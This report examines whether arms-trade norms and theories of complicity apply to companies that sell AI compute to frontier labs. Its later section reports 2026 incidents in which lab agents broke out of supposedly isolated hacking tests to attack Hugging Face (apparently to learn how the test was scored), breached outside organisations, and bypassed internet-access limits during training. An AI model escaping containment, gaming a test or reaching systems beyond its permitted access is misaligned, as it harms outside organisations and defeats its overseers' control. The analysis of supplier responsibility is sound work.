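# Where the Arms-Supplier Analogy Fails for AI Compute

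## The comparison and the arms-trade norms it borrows

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Compute suppliers sell it as chips or rent it out as a cloud service. Their most closely watched customers are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable AI models. A lab cannot build such models without enough compute, so people who worry about what the labs may build have started to ask what the suppliers owe the rest of the world. They often answer by comparing the suppliers with arms dealers. The comparison is attractive because it offers ready-made rules, which states and philosophers developed over a long debate about when one may sell weapons, and to whom.

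Few companies supply AI compute. The American firm Nvidia designs AI chips, which TSMC of Taiwan manufactures. Google and Amazon design rival chips, the TPU and Trainium. Cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and younger firms such as CoreWeave) fill data centres with these chips and rent out time on them. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel said that 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from the five largest cloud companies, and that Anthropic and Google had trained their leading models on TPUs. Huang answered that OpenAI was still "vastly Nvidia". A compute supplier can also be much more involved with its customers than a shopkeeper is. Huang called the number of Nvidia engineers assigned to the AI labs "insane", and said he was delighted to be an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel cited reports of investments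 of up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic.

### One argument, two conclusions

People who compare chips with weapons seldom write the argument out. In full it goes something like this:

1. Some goods give their buyer the power to do grave harm to people who have no part in the sale.
2. Weapons are the standard case, and whoever supplies them has duties that ordinary sellers lack: to get permission, to turn some buyers away, to find out what the buyer intends.
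3. Compute gives its buyer the power to do harm on a similar scale.
4. Supplying compute relates to that harm in the way that supplying weapons relates to the harm that weapons do.
5. So compute suppliers have the duties of arms suppliers.

Most public debate is about premise 3, the size of the danger. But the argument depends mainly on premise 4, which one can reject even while accepting that frontier AI is as dangerous as any weapon. A burst dam can kill more people than a shipload of rifles, yet nobody asks the cement company for a signed statement of how the buyer intends to use the cement. A supplier's duties depend on how the harm comes about, who suffers it and who the buyer is, as well as on the number of possible victims.

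The conclusion also contains two claims, which people conflate. The first is that selling AI chips to a rival state is like arming it. The second is that anyone who supplies a frontier lab, in any country, carries an arms supplier's responsibility.

The most famous comparison is about exports. Around the turn of 2026 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese customers, with a 25% cut for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January: "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." He added to the comparison a boast about Boeing having made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*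 (2026). The article also noted that his position was awkward, since Microsoft and Nvidia had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei uses the line about Boeing against people who defend chip sales to China on the ground that America wins when the world builds on American hardware. He argues that a seller's pride in having made some of the parts does nothing to justify the sale. The essay also gives his reasons for opposing these sales. He writes that chips and the tools for making them are "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he thinks the decisive period for building powerful AI very likely falls within those years. The Chinese government also already runs a high-tech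 surveillance state. Powerful AI could make that surveillance total at home and perhaps make the state dangerous to its neighbours.

When Patel put a loose version of the North Korea line to Huang three months later, Huang replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy." Patel, who had said he was playing devil's advocate, tried a comparison to enriched uranium instead, which Huang called "a lousy analogy". Patel then asked how compute could not be a weapon if it can run a model that breaks into all American software. (Anthropic had just held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding security holes.) Huang answered that researchers and governments should talk to one another and agree on what not to do with AI, and that the United States should stay ahead. Patel next made a weaker claim about the chip, that "it is not a nuclear weapon, but it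 enables a weapon of a kind". Huang said that one could say the same of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity.

Huang's best argument against the comparison is his remark about electricity. Power stations, universities and caterers all enable what a frontier lab does, so a duty that applied to everyone who enables its work would apply to nearly everybody. Patel fairly replied that the United States already restricts exports of the technology behind the most advanced memory chips, so governments can restrict some general-purpose inputs and leave others alone. Neither man said how governments should choose which inputs to restrict. Huang spent much of the rest of the exchange on other matters, such as the market share Nvidia would lose and the chips China could make for itself.

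Nuclear weapons are a strange comparison for Amodei's purpose, because there is no ordinary trade in them for chip sales to resemble, and the main treaty on the arms trade covers only conventional arms. If chips were like warheads, China would not be the particular problem, since nobody would want a private company in California to have them either. Amodei plainly does not believe this about chips, since his own company depends on them. In the same essay he supports "arming democracies" with AI, carefully and within limits, as the only way to hold off autocracies. His considered view therefore looks like a conventional arms policy that allows sales to allies but not to autocracies, which is much less strict than his nuclear comparison implies.

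Neither man makes the claim about the trade as a whole, but Amodei's essay contains some support for it. He ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres, and says a lab could in principle use its products to brainwash an enormous number of users. He concludes that the labs need watching, but not that Nvidia should treat Anthropic as an arms buyer.

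The two claims need separate arguments because they rest on different facts. The export claim depends on the character of one government, a race between two states, and a window of a few years. None of these helps show that a supplier wrongs anyone by selling to a domestic lab. Someone who fears the technology itself could even argue that domestic sales are worse, since the American labs are ahead. When people merge the two claims, they carry the shock of the North Korea comparison over to domestic sales, such as a delivery in Oregon.

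### Why selling arms is ever permissible

Premise 2 needs elaboration, because the duties of arms suppliers make sense only given a view of why there should be an arms trade at all. The political philosopher James Christensen offers one in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015), where he uses a single value both to defend the trade and to restrict it.

Christensen begins with the claim that all persons have a right to physical security, meaning a right against assault, torture, rape and killing. This right gives each state a duty to protect its own citizens, which it cannot do without weapons in any world we can realistically imagine. Universal disarmament is unrealistic, and even if it happened, some states would cheat and others might rearm later. Some states cannot make enough adequate weapons, so they have to import them, and a ban on all transfers would leave their people exposed through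 no fault of their own. Other states could make their own weapons, but inefficiently. Since weapons have a legitimate function, Christensen sees no reason why these states should not buy them too and put their factories to better use. If states may buy weapons, somebody must be free to sell them, and he adds a presumption in favour of letting private firms compete for the business.

The same right then sets two limits, the first of which is on types of weapon. Some weapons pose an excessive threat to people who are not legitimate targets, because the danger spreads too far or lasts too long. Nerve gas drifts away from the battlefield, and land mines go on killing for years after a war. Christensen's principle is that if it is wrong for anyone to use a thing, it is also wrong to enable others to use it and to profit from enabling them. He thinks using nuclear weapons is surely impermissible,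 but threatening to use them may not be, so he suggests in a note that one may not sell them unless one can be reasonably sure that the buyer will never fire them.

The second limit is on recipients. The right to security also forbids states to deprive anybody of safety, "wherever she resides". Regimes that kill and torture their own citizens, or attack other countries, violate this duty. A state that arms such a regime facilitates its crimes and so becomes complicit in them. Complicity is responsibility for helping someone else, the principal, commit a wrong. Christensen addresses his argument to states, but he says that his reasons also bind private sellers and that states may enforce the duty against them, which makes the argument easier to apply to Nvidia or Amazon.

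Christensen spends most of his effort on the reply, which governments do give, that arming an unpleasant regime may protect their own citizens, for instance against terrorism. He has four answers. First, the government has to show that the safety gain is real, since arming a regime may just as well create more enemies. Second, it has to show that its citizens have a claim to the extra safety. Nobody has a right to be as safe as possible, and a mother in a quiet neighbourhood does not wrong her child by failing to hire a guard. Third, it has to show that no acceptable alternative exists. Fourth, even if it shows all this, it may protect its citizens only by permissible means, just as a mother may not kill a stranger for his heart even if her child will die without a transplant. Christensen thinks that the harm done through arms sales to a regime like Uzbekistan's in the 2000s, which practised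 systematic torture, is impermissible in the same way. He also rejects the claims that sales give the supplier influence over the regime's conduct and that the regime would get its weapons anyway.

How much of this depends on the goods being weapons? Less than one might expect. He lists four ways in which arms transfers contribute to a regime's crimes:

- they provide the tools for coercing and killing people;
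- they strengthen the regime against dissidents at home;
- they strengthen it against outsiders who might step in to protect its victims;
- they signal that cooperation will continue whatever the regime does.

Only the first requires a weapon. The second and third could well be true of chips in the hands of a repressive government, and the fourth is true even of selling that government ordinary goods such as wheat.

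The permissive half of the argument changes more. Christensen appeals to national defence to justify selling arms, because arms are made to hurt people. Selling chips needs no such justification, because Nvidia's customers use them for work that ranges, on Huang's list, from drug discovery to fluid dynamics. A private lab also has no citizens it must protect, so it could not use Christensen's justification anyway. The permission to sell compute therefore needs little argument, and the whole dispute is about its limits.

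### The norms and the texts behind them

An arms-trade norm is a moral or legal rule about when, to whom and on what terms anyone may supply weapons. Most of the legal ones appear in the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Abramson, in *Special Report*, described it as the first set of shared worldwide rules for buying and selling many kinds of conventional weapons. The treaty came into force at the end of 2014. It binds states, not companies, and covers eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms. European Union member states have also had common rules on military exports since 2008, which the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) amended in April 2025.

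The first norm is **government authorisation**. Article 5 requires each state to run a national control system with a list of controlled goods, and Article 7 requires the state to issue any authorisation before the goods leave. In practice, this authorisation is an export licence, which is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a foreign buyer.

The treaty sets two thresholds for refusing a transfer. Article 6 prohibits a state from authorising a transfer that would break a Security Council arms embargo, or one that it knows, at the time, would serve genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. For all other transfers, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, or could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorist offences or organised crime.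 The exporter must consider ways to reduce the danger, and must refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", which gives the exporter a lot of discretion. The European commitment sounds firmer. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Arms Export Control* (2025), governments renewed a promise to prevent any export that meets the common criteria for denial.

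An **end-use statement** is a buyer's signed undertaking about who will use the goods and for what. Article 8 obliges the importing state to supply relevant information when the exporter asks for it, which may include end-use documents. The treaty therefore does not require the statement, though people tend to think of it as the core of arms control. The Council of the European Union's *User’s Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) gives European licensing officers more detailed advice, and opens its chapter on licensing with best practices for these documents.

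Article 11 covers **diversion**, the passing of goods to a user or use that the seller or its government did not approve. Every state involved in a transfer must take measures against it. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand, and may examine the parties, ask for further assurances or refuse the transfer. A state that detects a diversion must act, for example by alerting other countries or opening an investigation.

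The treaty is weakest on checks after delivery. If an exporter learns something new after granting a licence, Article 7 only encourages it to reassess the licence, and nothing in the treaty requires anyone to inspect the goods. The European guide goes further, with a section on verification after shipment, but even in Europe the language is soft. Under a draft of the 2025 amendment before the Council of the European Union (2025), member states would exchange information on end-use monitoring "where appropriate".

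Articles 12 and 13 of the Arms Trade Treaty govern public reporting. States must keep records of their export authorisations or actual exports for at least ten years and file a yearly report by 31 May. They may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

Separate treaties ban whole types of weapon. A 1997 convention, for example, prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines (Council of the European Union, 2025). Under Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, a state may not authorise a transfer that would break its other agreements on arms, so the bans it has joined also limit what it can license.

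Each of these norms has a reason, and each depends on facts about how the arms trade works. These facts are easy to miss because they are so often true in the arms trade.

| Norm | Reason for it | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Government authorisation | A seller who profits from a sale should not be the only judge of its danger to outsiders | Officials can stop the goods at a border; a list can separate dangerous goods from harmless ones; the government cares more about the danger than about the revenue |
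| Refusal where serious abuse is foreseeable | Selling is a way of helping, and nobody should help with an atrocity | There is a principal who will commit the wrong; officials can recognise the wrong in advance; the buyer has a record to judge by |
| End-use statement | The licensing office needs to know the purpose, and needs a promise to hold the buyer to | The buyer knows at the time of purchase what it will do; the use fits on a form |
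| Control of diversion | Approval covers one user, and a resale can undo it | The approved user is safer than the next one; the goods stay dangerous when they change hands; someone can trace them |
| Checks after delivery | The seller loses its hold on the buyer once the goods have gone | The goods sit in a known place; an inspector can tell use from misuse by looking |
| Public reporting | Other states and citizens can challenge only the sales they know about | Officials can count the goods; the exceptions for secrecy stay small |
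| Ban on a weapon type | Some weapons hurt the wrong people whoever uses them | The harm comes with the weapon and not with the user; a ban costs little of value |

The reasons in the middle column are reconstructed, and some are better supported than others. Christensen argues for the ones behind refusal and type bans. He also explains well, in a note, why diversion matters: a legitimate but unstable government may deserve its weapons when they arrive and lose them to militants a year later. The reasons for licensing and reporting are closer to common sense, and governments surely have others, such as using licensing as an instrument of foreign policy.

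### When a norm transfers

AI and weapons differ in many ways, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss comparisons between them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers the best evidence for this. It reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI governance. Nearly all the differences that critics raise appear in these works: AI is software, it advances quickly, private companies lead it, and it has uses across the economy. Hatz's central finding is that scholars use the comparison for several purposes that don't require close similarity.

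Comparing AI with nuclear technology gives writers a vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The comparison also provides warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme to lock in American superiority. One study in the review concludes that an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead will look no fairer to its rivals. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once discussed bolder ones. It can be instructive even where it fails. Many writers have explained why an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle,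 and readers can learn a good deal about AI from their explanations.

Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging a nuclear case and works that make no recommendations, so her 43 come largely from people who had already decided that the comparison was worth their time. Her review is therefore better evidence that the analogy has uses than of how often it misleads. Hatz also says explicitly that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and applying an arms-trade norm to a sale of compute is direct transfer. Comparing Nvidia to an arms maker to start a conversation requires very little likeness, but concluding from the comparison that Nvidia must refuse a particular order requires more, and in the respects relevant to that conclusion.

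A norm from the table transfers to compute if the reason for it still applies once the facts about arms are replaced with the facts about compute. It transfers unchanged if following the same rule would still serve that reason, and in changed form if serving it would take a different rule. If the reason no longer applies, the norm fails, and any danger that remains needs a model other than the arms trade.

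Christensen reasons in this way about rebels, though he doesn't call it a test. He argues that if a rebel group starts killing civilians, a state that sent troops or jets to help can recall them, but a state that sent rifles cannot get them back. Weapons are "a gift that keeps on giving". He adds that military training raises the same problem, because nobody can untrain a fighter. The worry therefore depends on whether the supplier can withdraw its help, not on whether that help includes weapons, which is why it applies to training but not to armed jets. By the same reasoning, chips in a buyer's warehouse are like the rifles, while rented time in a supplier's own data centre is more like the jets, since the supplier can switch it off.

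Under this test, an arms-trade norm may still apply to chips even though they are not weapons, because the reason for the norm may never have depended on the goods being weapons. The possibility that AI will prove as dangerous as a weapon is also not enough to show that a norm applies, because most of the norms in the table depend on more than the size of the danger.

The test can still go wrong if the reason for a norm is too vague, such as "prevent harm", which lets every norm transfer to everything, or too narrow, such as "keep tanks from warlords", which lets none transfer. A usable reason has to explain why states have this rule rather than another, and why they apply it to rifles but not to the steel in them. Article 4 of the treaty offers some guidance. It extends licensing from finished arms to parts and components, but only where the export is in a form that gives the buyer the capability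 to assemble the weapon. Raw materials and general-purpose machinery are not covered, so any reason for licensing that would include them is no longer the one behind the arms-trade rule.

### Two sales

This report uses two imaginary sales as running examples. In the **domestic sale**, a supplier sells 100,000 AI chips to a private frontier lab in its own country. In the **export sale**, the same supplier sells 100,000 identical chips to a state-linked buyer in a rival country. Because the chips are identical, if a norm applies to only one sale, the reason must be the buyer, the border or what the buyer will do.

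The export sale looks like an arms deal because it crosses a border, a government can license it, and a foreign buyer can be asked for a statement. Even here, one of the facts in the table is in doubt. Licensing depends on a government that cares more about the danger than the revenue, and in the H200 decision the licensing government took a quarter of the revenue.

The domestic sale has almost none of this. The treaty applies to export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, and its preamble reaffirms each state's right to regulate arms exclusively within its own territory, so it wouldn't cover the sale even if the goods were artillery. The norms can still apply, however. A border is a practical place for officials to check a shipment, but Christensen's reason for refusing to arm a brutal regime doesn't involve one. A rifle maker that supplies its own country's police, knowing that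 they shoot protesters, is as complicit as a foreign supplier.

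## First check: does the harm come from the buyer's use or from its development work?

A rifle maker that arms a violent police force is guilty only because the police commit crimes with its rifles. Philosophers call this kind of guilt derivative, and people usually have it in mind when they compare chip companies to arms dealers.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, distinguishes derivative liability from vicarious and direct liability. A commanding officer may be vicariously liable for what her soldiers do because of her rank, even if she has done nothing wrong. A person is directly liable for harm that she herself culpably causes. She is derivatively liable for a wrong that somebody else committed if she acted wrongly by aiding or encouraging it.

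### The conditions of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give the most detailed account of what makes a helper complicit. Somebody else, the principal, must commit a wrong, and the helper must contribute to it by an act that is neither involuntary nor accidental. She must know of the wrongdoing, and she must either know that her act contributes to it or have no excuse for not knowing. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, so an arms dealer who cares only about the money is still complicit, even if he would prefer that the guns were never used.

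*On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of the book of the same name, separates complicity from more and less serious kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. Involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong long after the event, falls short of complicity. An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, illustrates the line between contributing to a wrong and being a co-principal with two computing cases. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it. Consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A chip company whose engineers work alongside its customers should consider which of these cases it resembles.

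The summary also gives a formula for how much blame a helper bears:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness. RF is her responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and what she knew. BF is the badness of the principal's wrong. CF is the size of her contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the harm, and how easily it could be reversed. SP is how far she shared the principal's wrongful purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula still helps identify cases where the helper bears no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an RF of zero, so she bears no blame. A supplier that shares no wrongful purpose has an SP of zero, which leaves only the first product, and that product is zero whenever BF is zero. If the principal does nothing wrong, its helper bears no blame as an accomplice, however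 many people get hurt.

Not every theory has this result. *Complicity* (Kutz 2000) describes a bank robbery in which a guard dies. One of the robbers bought the shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the robber's police record but didn't. Kutz asks whether the dealer is one of the "they" who robbed the bank. On Lepora and Goodin's conditions, he could at least be complicit if his ignorance was his own fault. Kutz's theory makes it harder to call him complicit, because it bases complicity on participatory intentions, meaning intentions to do one's part in something a group does together, and the dealer intended only to sell a gun.

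Compute suppliers are harder to excuse than the gun dealer on this theory. A company that invests in the labs and assigns its own engineers to them, as Nvidia does, intends to take part in building frontier AI. Under Kutz's principle, participants are answerable for the harm a group causes as well as the wrongs it does. A supplier might therefore be answerable for an accident in a project it had joined, but not if it had merely filled an order.

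An arms sale to a regime that tortures its citizens easily meets Lepora and Goodin's conditions. The regime does wrong on purpose, the weapons help it do so, and the supplier knows this from the news. Christensen has this kind of complicity in mind when he argues against arming oppressive governments.

### Accidents in the lab's own work

Suppose a shell factory explodes and kills people in the next street. The company that sold it the explosive may bear some responsibility, for example if it knew how carelessly the factory stored it. But the Arms Trade Treaty would not help decide this, because it is about what buyers do with finished weapons.

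Much of what people fear from frontier labs resembles the explosion. The lab intends no harm, and the danger arises while it trains, tests or runs its own product. Until recently this danger was mostly hypothetical, but in 2026 agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) from several labs reached systems outside the labs.

The largest known case began on 11 July with a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a group of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skill, and no human had wanted Hugging Face attacked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’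 behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. The earliest test was in April, and one model released code that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause most other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI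 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

The damage in these cases was small by the standards of the arms trade. Companies had intruders in their systems, and it is hard to name a victim of the September incident. The incidents are weak evidence that frontier AI could kill people on a large scale. They are much better evidence that harm can arise before any customer chooses to misuse anything, since in each case it reached outsiders or could have. Some of the work was a precaution, because labs test their models for hacking skill partly to find out how dangerous they are.

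A supplier can be complicit here only if the labs did something wrong. Nobody at either lab set out to break into anything, but Anthropic ran tests with the wrong settings for months, and OpenAI failed to isolate agents that it was testing for their ability to break in. If these were failures of reasonable care, the labs wronged the organisations concerned and BF is above zero, but it is not if the labs took every reasonable precaution and were unlucky. The published facts suggest carelessness, though neither lab's case has been tested in anything like a trial.

 

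Anthropic's case looks the more careless of the two, because a correctly configured test would have kept its models away from strangers' systems.

### Can one be complicit in carelessness?

Criminal lawyers have argued about this for decades, because the law normally calls someone an accomplice only if she meant to help. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, asked whether that restriction makes sense, given that we punish people who recklessly cause a death and could also punish those who recklessly help someone else cause one. His subject is criminal liability, but most of his argument is moral. Mellema, in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, argues that moral complicity reaches further than legal complicity unless one is a strict consequentialist.

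One reason for the restriction is that an accomplice should be about as guilty as the person she helps. Kadish imagines a pistol coach who picks a safe practice ground although she knows of a substantial risk that a student will use the occasion to shoot a man he has threatened. If the student kills the man, he is guilty of murder, but the coach isn't because she only risked the killing. This difference disappears when the person being helped is also merely reckless. Kadish adapts a case from the English lawyer Glanville Williams, in which a father gives his son the car keys to fetch petrol. In Kadish's more extreme version, the father knows that his son can barely drive and takes wild risks, and the son goes for a joyride and kills someone. Both recklessly endangered other people, the son by his driving and the father by handing over the keys, so Kadish sees no reason to deny that the father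 is guilty of manslaughter.

Williams objected, in the milder version, that the father was reckless with his keys, while the charge was reckless driving. Kadish replies that accomplices never perform the principal's act. Someone who hands over a weapon, for example, doesn't strike the blow. Williams also called the father's conduct a mere failure to prevent the offence. Kadish is plainly right to reply that handing over the keys provides the means of committing it.

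 Supplying chips provides the means in the same way.

Another reason for the restriction is that people should be able to go about their business without worrying what others will do with their help. Williams gave the examples of a barman whose customer may drive home drunk and a taxi driver who suspects that his passenger is up to no good. Kadish answers that recklessness requires much more than suspicion. He uses the definition in the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, which requires the helper to consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He adds that the help should make a substantial difference to the crime. Showing an arsonist how to fasten a car's seat belt, or cleaning a glass for a drunken guest, is too trivial and too easy to find elsewhere.

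This condition partly answers Huang's remark that electricity, too, enables whatever AI does. It excludes the lab's caterer, because another caterer would do as well, but not a supplier of 100,000 advanced chips. The power company is a harder case, since a large data centre can't easily find another one.

The worry about ordinary business is also much weaker for compute than for bars and taxis. A barman serves hundreds of strangers in a night, whereas a compute supplier has a handful of enormous customers, negotiates with them for months and sends them engineers. It could ask how they contain their models with little extra effort. The comparison with law-abiding people is a bigger problem. If every supplier sells to every lab without asking, none of them departs from ordinary conduct, so they all pass the test. A moral version of the test would have to compare a supplier's conduct with what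 a careful company would do, whether or not such a company exists.

Kadish thinks the restriction really comes from an ethic of individualism, which holds that what other people do is their responsibility unless we choose to join in, and he finds this hard to defend. If a driver with bald tyres skids and kills a hitchhiker, nobody thinks she is less guilty because the accident also required rain, a frost and a hitchhiker. Yet we do think the father is less guilty because the death also required his son's driving. Kadish still opposes a general law against reckless complicity because he thinks America overuses its criminal law, but this is not an objection to a moral judgement.

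Moriarty, in *Dumb and Dumber* (2010), accepts the moral point but doubts that it should be called complicity. The classic accomplice intends to help, so a reckless accomplice looks like a contradiction. Prosecutors also cannot easily argue that the helper caused the harm, because courts tend to treat the recklessness of the person helped as a new cause that displaces the helper's. That leaves the offence of reckless endangerment, which punishes people for the risk they themselves create. Moriarty reports that about 60% of American states have this offence, generally as a minor one with a maximum sentence of about a year in prison. He finds this too lenient when somebody has died, and proposes a new offence for people who recklessly help reckless wrongdoers.

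One of Moriarty's cases is uncomfortably close to a lab's safety test. A guest at a party found a loaded pistol under the sofa and, meaning well, tried to unload it. He made a mistake, and the pistol fired through the floor and killed a woman in the flat below. Prosecutors charged the guest over her death, but not whoever had left the pistol at the party. Moriarty thinks that leaving it there was probably gross negligence, although the law of complicity does not cover it.

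### Taking part in a risk

If helping a careless person is a wrong in its own right, perhaps the supplier's guilt never derived from the buyer's. Bazargan-Forward argues this even for ordinary accomplices. Suppose I want an enemy dead and ask a friend to kill him, expecting a 60% chance that the friend will do it. Now suppose I instead build a machine to kill him that works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, I seem equally liable in both cases, because in each I culpably did something that caused his death. Similarly, Bazargan-Forward holds that a person who supplies a gun for a robbery is liable because she acted in a way that risked causing a robbery. On this view, the robber's direct role in the harm doesn't change the basis of her liability.

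On this view, arms suppliers are directly liable too, so arms and compute differ less than they seem to. But in each of these examples the helper wants the crime to happen or takes a share of the loot, whereas a compute supplier does not want an accident. Its liability has to be based on the risk alone, as a reckless driver's is.

The traditional objection to direct liability is that a person's free choice breaks the causal chain, so the robbery is the robber's doing. Bazargan-Forward rejects this as bad metaphysics. Even if the objection is sound, it is weaker for a compute supplier than for an arms supplier. People at OpenAI chose to use the chips for a test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but none of them chose the break-in. Direct liability therefore fits lab accidents better than the arms trade.

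The accounts differ in what they require of a supplier:

| Account | What must be true of the lab | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity in a deliberate wrong | It will do wrong on purpose | Find out what the buyer intends, and refuse one that intends wrong |
| Complicity in recklessness | It takes risks that it cannot justify | Find out how the buyer works, and refuse a careless one or insist on changes |
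| Direct part in imposing a risk | Nothing: it may be as careful as anyone could be | Judge the risk itself, reduce it where possible, and withhold supply if it remains unjustified |

The direct account is stricter because a supplier can't excuse itself by saying that its customer is well run. If the technology is dangerous even in careful hands, the supplier has helped expose outsiders to that danger. The account is also more lenient because a risk can be worth taking. We let people run railways and chemical plants that will occasionally kill someone, though no one may help with a massacre even if the profits will pay for a hospital.

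It also requires an estimate of the odds, which both suppliers and their critics are guessing at. If, to use invented numbers, one training run in ten produces a model that could do great damage, one such model in twenty escapes, and one escape in fifty badly hurts outsiders, then the chance of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 per run. Kadish observes that each further person on whom the harm depends makes it less likely, until the risk is no longer substantial. Whether 1 in 10,000 is substantial surely depends on how bad the harm would be, since a chance that is trivial when a shed might burn down is alarming when a whole city might be killed.

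Another difficulty is that a lab often has several suppliers, and perhaps none of them makes a difference on its own. Bazargan-Forward discusses a villain who collects far more donations than he needs to hire an assassin, so no single donor's money is necessary. He thinks the donors are liable because the villain has promised to act for them, which makes him their agent to some degree. An ordinary sale of chips creates no such relation, since OpenAI doesn't train its models on Nvidia's behalf. An investment comes closer to creating one, because the investor hands over money on the understanding that the company will pursue a stated plan. A supplier that also owns part of its customer therefore has a weaker claim to be a bystander.

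### What the supplier could have known

Complicity in recklessness and direct risk-taking both depend on what the supplier knew, or should have known, when it supplied the compute. Before July 2026 a supplier had good reason to know that frontier models could break into computer systems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back on 7 April, had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic launched a coalition, Project Glasswing, to repair critical systems before similar models spread. Barry (2026) points out in *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* that Nvidia was a launch partner. Nvidia's chief executive didn't mention the partnership when Patel asked him a few days later about models that endanger the United States. He said, "it's not good. So let's not let it happen."

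A supplier can know that a model is able to break into systems without knowing that a particular lab will let it out by mistake. A company that sold chips a year earlier had no way to foresee a faulty test. A cloud company is better placed, but tracking how much processing power a customer uses won't ordinarily show what the customer's agents are doing. The labs themselves were slow to notice. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July concerned tests that went back to April. It would be unfair to blame a supplier for not noticing a problem that the lab running the test had also missed.

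After July the excuse is weaker. In another of Moriarty's cases, police had arrested a young driver for speeding three times in 21 months. His parents had the legal power to cancel his licence, but instead they helped him buy a fast car and parts to make it faster. He hit and killed a cyclist. His parents couldn't have predicted that particular accident, but they knew he repeatedly sped. A supplier that delivers more chips to a lab after a series of escapes is in a similar position if the lab hasn't changed its practices.

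Unlike the young driver, the labs reacted. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies took the problem seriously. But OpenAI's September incident came after its pause, so a supplier can't assume that a pause has solved the problem. By the autumn of 2026, a supplier that doesn't ask a lab about containment is ignoring a known risk. If it asks and gets a convincing answer, it may reasonably keep supplying the lab.

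The point at which a supplier's knowledge matters depends on how it provides compute. Lepora and Goodin grade a helper's contribution partly by how frequent and reversible it is. A chip seller decides once, and what it learns later can affect only the next order. A cloud company keeps contributing as long as it leaves the machines running, so it has to reconsider whenever it learns something new.

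### Deliberate misuse

Some of the danger from frontier labs resembles that of the arms trade, because some users want to use a finished model to do harm. Barry reports that Anthropic shut down state-sponsored Chinese operations that had tried to abuse its Claude models.

In such cases, though, the lab is in the arms dealer's position. It chooses the customers, sees at least some of what they do and can cut them off. The compute supplier is one step further back, like a company that sells machine tools to a gun factory. Its contribution is less proximate, in Lepora and Goodin's terms, and the harm depends on one more person's choice, so it bears less of the blame, but still some. A supplier that knows a lab lets criminals use its models freely has all the knowledge that complicity requires. A cloud company that runs the finished model is closer to the misuse than a company whose chips helped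 to train it, because the cloud company's processors produce every harmful answer.

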